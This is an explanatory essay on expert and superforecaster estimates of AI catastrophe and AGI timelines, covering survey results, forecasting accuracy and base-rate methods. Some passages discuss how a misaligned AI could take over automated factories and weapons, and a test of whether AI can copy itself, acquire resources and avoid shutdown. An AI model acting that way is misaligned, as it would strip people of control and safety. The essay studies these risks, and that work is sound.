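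Her example is set in 2040. AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch everyone. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and few new ones have replaced them. Any one of these problems might be manageable, but each makes the others harder to solve. For instance, it is hard to organise people against a cyberattack when they trust neither the news nor the government.

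The job losses in this scenario are far larger than economists expect. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall by only about an eighth by 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly. But the scenario doesn't depend only on the size of the job losses, and a society under several other strains might cope badly with smaller ones.

Gradual disempowerment builds up slowly, like accumulative risk, but it doesn't have to end in a collapse. The economy could keep growing without people having any say in it. Carlsmith's argument covers gradual change as well as sudden disasters, because many AI systems could gain power over a period of years.

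Narayanan and Kapoor think job losses, inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power are extremely serious, and more important than a takeover if AI is a normal technology. They doubt these harms would be existential, noting that the Industrial Revolution also brought exploitation and upheaval, and societies responded with new political movements. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those movements got much of their strength from the fact that 19th-century factories couldn't run without workers. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the economy will always need people. People keep their influence if they are still needed to specify and supervise what AI does, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but the Industrial Revolution is a poor guide if AI takes over that work too.

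An accumulative threat is hard to date. If society collapsed in 2090 after decades of mounting harm, that would fit the prediction that AI will become a serious threat within 50 to 200 years. But the threat would have been growing during the same decades in which AI was predicted to be mainly an economic disruption.

Automation could also make a takeover easier. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned AI could control automated factories, laboratories and weapons much more easily than ones that need human workers. Workers can refuse to cooperate, sabotage the machines or raise the alarm. Each human job in a power station or an army is a small obstacle to a takeover, even if the employer sees it only as a cost. If organisations take decades to automate such jobs, the delay will protect people from a takeover as well as from unemployment.

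## What odds do forecasters give for 2050, 2100 and later?

Most forecasters who have estimated the odds think an AI catastrophe this century is unlikely, though few rule it out. In 2026, the typical expert on one large panel put the chance of a global AI catastrophe at 1% to 5% by 2050 and 2% to 10% by 2100, depending on how fast AI improves. Few surveys cover later dates, but in one small study that did, the more sceptical participants thought severe harm from AI was more likely in the 22nd century than in the rest of the 21st.

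### When experts expect AGI

The 2026 figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts took part in that round: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

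In April and May 2026 the institute asked panelists to forecast whether most of the panel would ever agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the typical expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does happen, experts gave a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

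The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Even so, the experts think AGI will probably exist before 2076, when the second prediction's period begins, though it could exist for a long time before it threatened anyone.

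The panel also rated how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance and levels 9 and 10 together the same chance. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

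These answers predate the autumn's mathematical results. In 2025 the typical expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040 (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so the panel might well give earlier dates for AGI if asked again now.

### The chance of a global catastrophe

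In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists gave separate answers for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress by 2030, which closely resembled those in the economists' survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about a catastrophe of the same size in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October that year, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. The table combines Hadshar's figures for the tournament with those in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

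| Median chance of a global AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The LEAP experts' figures for slow progress are close to the 2022 superforecasters' figures, and their figures for rapid progress are close to the 2022 AI experts'. A later study found that the two 2022 groups did not disagree mainly about the speed of progress, although these similarities might suggest that they did.

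In both of LEAP's scenarios, about half of this century's risk comes before 2050. If progress is rapid, the risk grows by 0.2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and by 0.1 points a year after that. The experts still think the world will very probably reach 2050 without a global AI catastrophe, as the first prediction requires.

The overall risk depends on how likely each scenario is. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. If the risk after moderate progress is between the risks after slow and rapid progress, the overall chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2100 is between about 3% and 7%. This range is only a rough guide because it combines the economists' views on progress with a different group's views on danger.

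Progress could also be slower than in the LEAP survey's "slow" scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even this scenario includes advances that experts dispute, such as household robots by 2030. Someone who expects slower progress has no scenario to choose, and might put the risk below 2%.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

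The panel thinks smaller disasters are likely. The typical expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the typical superforecaster gave 70%. If AI progress is rapid, experts also saw about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Such a change could be a serious threat even if nobody died.

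A later round, in June and July, covered the benefits of AI and gave no new odds of catastrophe. Experts expect American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Experts can expect rapid progress to make life longer and richer and still see a one in ten chance that it ends in catastrophe.

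### Eight weeks of argument

After the 2022 tournament, the institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed strongly about AI worked together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

Eleven sceptics took part, nine of them superforecasters, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven participants, who were concerned about AI, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They argued online and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other side's view. Together with the researchers, they suggested about 250 events by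 2030 that might change their minds.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which there are fewer than a million people or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year. This is much narrower than a permanent loss of humanity's power, because it excludes a future in which AI rules forever over billions of comfortable people. One concerned participant lowered an estimate from 65% to 55% partly because AI might take over without killing everyone.

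The typical concerned participant's forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the typical sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Several concerned participants had become more hopeful because governments and the public were starting to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The gap between the two groups was smaller for a less extreme outcome. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

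Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics said never.

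The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. AI that can do 95% of mental work may still need people for the rest, and robots may take much longer to develop than software. Societies may decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave this outcome a 20% chance by 2100. People and AI might also merge gradually, so that neither displaces the other. Much of this resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow economic change, extended over centuries.

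### What the sceptics expect after 2100

One sceptic, whom the researchers call James, said he would judge the risk very differently if the question covered the three centuries after this one. He thought that AGI would take longer to arrive than experts expect, that a superintelligence would take time to become misaligned, and that killing everyone would also take a long time.

The researchers also asked both groups about a broader set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median country scored about 5.7 on that scale in 2020 to 2022. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes, and the sceptics gave a 30% chance.

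If the sceptics' 30% reflected a constant yearly risk over the thousand years, the chance of a severe outcome within *t* years would be 1 − 0.7^(*t*/1000), which is about 2% for 50 years and 7% for 200 years. This is only an illustration, and it isn't comparable with the sceptics' 0.12% for 2100, because most severe outcomes are not existential catastrophes.

The sceptics' own answers put much more of the risk in the next two centuries:

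| Median chance of a severe outcome | Concerned group | Sceptics | Sceptics' 30%, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 3.4% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 24% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% | 70% |

The sceptics' column adds up to about 110% because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. It implies a chance of roughly 20% by 2200, about three times what an even spread over time would give. The risk per decade is about 1 percentage point before 2100, 1.2 points in the 22nd century and 0.2 points after that.

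This is the closest any of these forecasts comes to the prediction that AI will become a serious threat within 50 to 200 years. If the risk is spread evenly within each period, the sceptics' figures give about a 5% chance of a severe outcome before 2076, and about another 15 percentage points between 2076 and 2226. Someone who shares their view can reasonably expect most of the danger in the next two centuries to come after 2076. But the same figures also give about a four in five chance that no severe outcome happens by 2200.

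The sceptics and the concerned group also had different disasters in mind. For the period up to 2100, the sceptics gave a 6.5% chance of very low well-being, caused for example by a global surveillance state, and only about a 0.06% chance of extinction. The concerned group gave 3% and about 15%. The two groups therefore agree less than their overall figures of 30% and 40% suggest. For the period after 2100, participants gave only combined figures, so the sceptics' 12% for the 22nd century can't be divided between very low well-being and extinction.

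Forecasters in the 2022 tournament differed in a similar way on timing. After it ended, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. On that assumption, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so two thirds of the risk came after 2100. Experts gave 6% and 7%, with most of the risk before 2100.

### Why the argument changed so few minds

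Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main explanation. Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement. The best question participants found for narrowing it was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

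The sceptics' estimates could change more than that small effect suggests. If testers found these abilities, the typical sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics gave such a finding only a 1% chance, while the concerned group gave it 25%.

Economic growth was a poor guide to danger because participants disagreed about what rapid growth would mean. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. One reasoned that AI able to produce such growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Another replied that people could enjoy such growth only if they had learned to control AI.

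Longer horizons explained more of the disagreement, and so did habits of thought that had little to do with AI. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes and how people respond to danger, while the concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see a danger demonstrated.

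Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether this difference counts against the concerned group. One pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument to explain why it will happen. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. Both are right, and the second point is a reason to be cautious about any high estimate. But precedent is weaker evidence than usual here, because nobody has built a machine that surpasses people at most mental work.

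### Forecasts from people who work on AI risk

People who work on AI risk mostly give earlier dates and higher odds. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk answered a survey. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, even though the definition required AI to be able to do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people.

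Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. This isn't directly comparable to the concerned group's 20% in 2023, which didn't include disempowerment. Several respondents thought disempowerment was much more likely than extinction, and some doubted that it would necessarily be bad. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger, but the link was weak, which supports treating when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be as separate questions.

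A survey of medians doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, gave a range of 2027 to 2195 for the arrival of superintelligence, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave 2028 to 2165. Each gave a 10% chance to an earlier arrival and a 10% chance to a later one or none at all. Their ranges are probably narrower now, since in November all of the group's forecasters expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

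A forecaster can think superintelligence will probably arrive within ten years and still give a range of more than a century, because the late end covers the possibility that progress stalls. So the inclusion of 2165 or 2195 in these ranges doesn't mean those dates are likely. Someone planning for AI has to take the early end as seriously as the late end.

### A much lower bar for "catastrophic"

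MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* seems far more alarming than the other studies. Its panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organisations take no new precautions. LEAP's experts put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by the same date at no more than 1%, even if progress is rapid.

Most of this difference comes from how the two define "catastrophic". In the MIT study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. LEAP's threshold is more than 800 million deaths. A year of fraud could come close to the MIT study's financial threshold without killing anyone, since Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025.

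The MIT study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The study ran three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The method reduces pressure to agree with famous colleagues, but it can't correct for who is on the panel. The published figures are averages, so a few very high answers can raise them. Among the 11 sceptics of 2023, for example, the average final estimate was 0.46%, almost four times the median.

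The MIT experts put several risks, including inequality and unemployment, above 10% even if governments and companies take practical precautions. By their standard, a severe enough economic disruption would itself be a catastrophe, so the two predictions would partly overlap.

### How the choice of people changes the odds

All of these numbers depend on who answers. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 put the risk at 20% and 900 put it at 1%. If 60 of the worried researchers answer a survey but only 45 of the others do, the median answer is 20%, although nine in ten researchers in the field put the risk at 1%. This can happen even if everyone answers honestly, because people who fear a danger are more willing to answer questions about it.

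The selection effect is strongest in the February survey. People who think AGI is a century away, or harmless, rarely work on preventing an AI catastrophe. The organisers acknowledged that their respondents probably leaned towards high estimates, and some respondents had also read memos about particular risks before answering. The survey is useful evidence of this community's views, but poor evidence of the views of AI researchers in general.

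The problem was milder in the 2022 tournament, where 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 2023 study chose its participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% shows how far apart the two camps were, but not how many people belong to each.

The way forecasters are selected can also lower the odds. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolve within a year or two, where expecting little change is often a good strategy. Hadshar adds that they are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another at length, so 80 similar answers may provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

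LEAP has the broadest group of experts, because it includes economists and people from industry as well as computer scientists, so its figures are the best single guide to expert opinion. However, about a third of the experts in its second round worked at policy think tanks, and the panel may attract people who think AI will matter a great deal.

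## How reliable are forecasts over 50 to 200 years?

Expert opinion about 2100 is useful only if experts can forecast that far ahead accurately, and nobody has tested this systematically. In the longest good test, which covers 25 years, forecasters did quite well on matters that change slowly. AI, however, has changed much faster than most forecasters expected.

### The record over 25 years

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score or depend on statistics that nobody kept collecting. Some of the precise ones were good. A 1980 forecast was for the world's population to grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion.

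In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also made forecasts about 40 possible secessions and border changes.

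The scores in the table are the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Average error | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
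| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Errors grew the further ahead people forecast, partly because more things happen in 25 years than in five. On borders, forecasters' errors were 40% smaller over five years than if they had always predicted no change, and still 35% smaller over 25 years. Expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. Specialists gave the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years an average 72% chance of doing so, and gave the countries that didn't an average of 9%.

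Tetlock and colleagues extended these trends and projected that border forecasts would become no better than a coin toss just after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists would still beat one after 100. Both projections are based on three data points per curve and very few forecasters.

The researchers chose questions to give forecasters a fair chance. Fewer than a quarter of the cases changed in 25 years, and forecasters could compare dozens of countries. The first arrival of AGI is a single event with no past cases to compare it with. The answer scale also went up in steps of 10 percentage points, so forecasters rounded very small chances down to zero. Someone who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who put it at 4% would both have answered zero.

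The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. For the next ten years, the specialists said 5% and the others said 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse with the same knowledge and reasoning. For the next 100 years, both gave almost the same estimate, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help anyone choose between long-range forecasts.

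### How forecasters did on AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included shorter-range questions, and the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

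Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. In 2022 superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. The same forecasters expected much faster progress than occurred in making clean hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their underestimates of AI.

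Luck played some part in the Olympiad result. The two AI systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. A harder set might have delayed the medal by a year, but probably not by much more. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems got perfect scores at the July 2026 Olympiad.

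Later forecasts also fell behind quickly. In 2025, LEAP forecast a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Karger and colleagues reported wide disagreement, with a quarter of the experts giving less than 30%. Only a year later, one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI. One early success doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong, but if the chance is the same each year, 60% over 15 years implies only about a 6% chance in the first year.

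In another LEAP round, the typical expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

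Some forecasters did better when predicting AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasts by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. As a group, they predicted test scores roughly correctly but underestimated AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Those who expected human-level AI soon were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it late, so a year of accurate forecasts is weak evidence that someone's date for human-level AI is right.

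### Why being wrong about ability doesn't settle the danger

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. So although superforecasters were the most wrong about AI's abilities, the tournament doesn't support the conclusion that they are also wrong to think AI fairly safe.

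One reason is that the sceptics' case does not depend much on AI staying weak. The sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI by 2100. They thought the risk was low because of how they expected people to respond, and a mathematics medal for AI is little evidence about that response.

The errors still matter, because LEAP's experts think a global AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. An expert who learns that progress is faster than expected should therefore raise their overall estimate of the risk.

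In 2022, superforecasters gave a 98% chance that the century would end without a global AI catastrophe, and AI experts gave 88%. If no catastrophe happens in the 78 years to 2100, that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, which would not settle which group forecast better.

### How wording moves the date by 70 years

The largest published survey of AI researchers shows how much a forecast can depend on the question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues in October 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation.

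| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because respondents to both questions were told to consider only what would be feasible. Those who got the occupation question first considered truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers, then named a job that would be one of the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the word "task" doesn't bring to mind, but Grace and colleagues don't know the cause.

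The second prediction's window of 50 to 200 years runs from 2076 to 2226. The survey's date of 2116 falls inside it, while 2047 comes almost 30 years before the window starts, so someone could quote the same survey in support of either view.

Even the form of the answer affects the forecast. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task, and the other half gave the chance of this by particular years. The 50% point was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second.

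### What the same researchers said about extinction

Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better than people. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and the average was 9%. Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

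One of those questions covered only the next 100 years, according to AI Impacts, which ran the survey. Of the researchers asked that question, 41% gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked the version without a deadline. Most of the danger these researchers see therefore seems to lie within a century.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that human-level machines would be built. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk.

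His point about the assumption applies to the first question but not obviously to the direct ones, which refer only to "future AI advances" or to advanced AI that people can't control. Respondents' answers to those were at least as high. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. Respondents gave quick estimates without having to explain them, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting what societies will do with it. Grace replied that it is still worth knowing whether researchers in the field see a danger.

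Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered with a percentage gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100. When people instead answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

A forecasting question can also measure something other than what readers think it measures. LEAP's experts forecast what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Their average for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But one expert might be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate". Another might see a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone would choose "rapid",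 and think that otherwise no one would. Both would forecast a share of 23%, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The institute corrected its description after critics pointed this out, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* records.

AI Impacts ran its survey of researchers again in 2024. It said in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but they were still not on its blog in May 2026. The latest published answers are therefore three years old and predate the first reasoning models.

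### A forecast from the calendar alone

A forecaster who distrusts expert opinion can start from how long people have tried to build AGI without success. The 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the outset that every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is:

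*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so there have been 70 years without AGI. The chance of AGI is therefore 50 ÷ 121, or 41%, within 50 years and 200 ÷ 271, or 74%, within 200 years. The chance that it arrives between 2076 and 2226 is 33%, and the chance that it arrives later or never is 26%.

The rule has an absurd consequence. In 1956, with no failures yet, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out to repair it. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) replaced Laplace's rule with a family of rules that depend on four choices:

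- **The first-trial probability** is the chance of success in the first year of trying.
- **The number of virtual successes** determines how firmly the forecaster holds to that first estimate as failures accumulate.
- **The start date** is when serious attempts began.
- **The trial definition** determines whether to count years or something else, such as amounts of research.

With one virtual success, as in Laplace's rule, and a first-trial probability of *p*, the chance of AGI within *m* years becomes *m* ÷ (1/*p* + *n* + *m* − 1). The table shows how much this chance changes with *p* and the start date. The alternative start dates are 1837, when Charles Babbage described a general-purpose mechanical computer, and 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

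| Start date | Chance in the first year | AGI within 50 years | AGI within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1837 | 1 in 2 | 21% | 51% |
| 1956 | 1 in 2 | 41% | 74% |
| 2012 | 1 in 2 | 77% | 93% |
| 1956 | 1 in 100 | 23% | 54% |
| 1956 | 1 in 300 | 12% | 35% |
| 1956 | 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 16% |

A forecaster chooses the first-trial probability using a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to learn from. The historical record doesn't show which cases are the right comparison for AGI. A forecaster who compares it with powered flight, which inventors achieved, will choose a higher probability than one who compares it with commercial fusion power, which researchers have pursued for decades without success.

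Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives a 5% to 35% chance of AGI by 2100, with a central estimate of 20%. If the chance of achieving AGI was 1 in 300 in the first year, and 64 years had passed without success by 2020, the chance by 2100 comes to 18%, close to his central estimate.

Counting research instead of years can change the result substantially. Suppose the next 50 years bring ten times as much AI research as the past 70. If each equal amount of research counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 91% within 50 years, compared with 41% when counting years. Counting research is better if progress depends on effort, and spending on AI is growing very fast.

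The semi-informative priors method estimates the chance of AGI from how long people have tried and failed to build it. It stops a forecaster from treating 70 years of failure as proof that AGI is centuries away. Its main fault is that it ignores progress, so a year in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis counts as a failure, just like a year in which researchers achieve nothing. The lack of a clear-cut "first trial" is a lesser problem, since people did start trying at some point, though a commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* says it makes the method useless. The method is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only how long people have been trying, but much better evidence is available in 2026.

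Forecasts from more elaborate models vary at least as widely. Grace and colleagues list median dates for human-level or transformative AI that range from 2052, in a model based on the computing power of biological brains, to after 3000, in one based on the number of insights researchers still need.

### How forecasters have changed their minds

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has revised his AGI forecast by decades. By his own account, his median date was 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, and 2030 by the end of 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. It was 2027 at the end of 2022 and had returned to 2030 by late 2025. In less than three years, his forecast went from about 50 years away, near the start of the 50-to-200-year window, to a decade away.

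Groups of forecasters have also changed their predictions. In the 2016 survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2061. That date barely changed in the 2022 survey, to 2060, but moved up to 2047 over the next 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their date for machines that can do every occupation went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

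Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something new, but the direction of those revisions should be unpredictable. Someone who expects to give an earlier date next year already has a reason to give it now. Since 2022, several groups have moved mostly toward earlier dates, which suggests that they were too slow to take the trend seriously. Kokotajlo, however, moved to a later date, from 2027 to 2030.

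Most people's opinions change less than averages suggest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, then rated it again nine months later. The second time, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. Of the full group, 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point.

These revisions roughly indicate how much to trust a forecast date. If new evidence can move a thoughtful forecaster's median by 40 years in under three years, it could move a median of 2100 or 2150 just as far. Hanson's median of 2150 has changed little, but that doesn't make it more accurate.

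### What a very long forecast is good for

*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* argues that very long forecasts are more like opinion polls than predictions. That is a fair description, but polls can still be useful. When similar people answer the same question again, as the AI researchers did in 2022 and 2023, the wording can't explain the change in their answers. The 13-year shift in their answers is therefore more informative than either forecast date.

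Long forecasts can also show whether someone's beliefs are consistent. A 1% risk of catastrophe each year adds up to 87% over 200 years (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), so someone who believes in that risk can't also believe that humanity will probably be safe for two centuries, unless they expect the risk to fall. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 18%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would favour the lower figure by only about 1.2 to 1, so waiting that long would do little to show which figure is right.

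The prediction that AI will become a serious threat only in 50 to 200 years implies that the danger will stay low for 50 years and then rise. Elapsed time alone doesn't suggest that pattern for AGI, since Laplace's rule makes AGI more likely to arrive in the next 50 years than in the 150 after them. Anyone who expects the delay needs a specific reason for it, such as an ability that current training methods can't produce or physical work that robots can't learn. Researchers can test those reasons within a few years, long before anyone can check the forecast itself.

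## What should be done now if the date is unknown?

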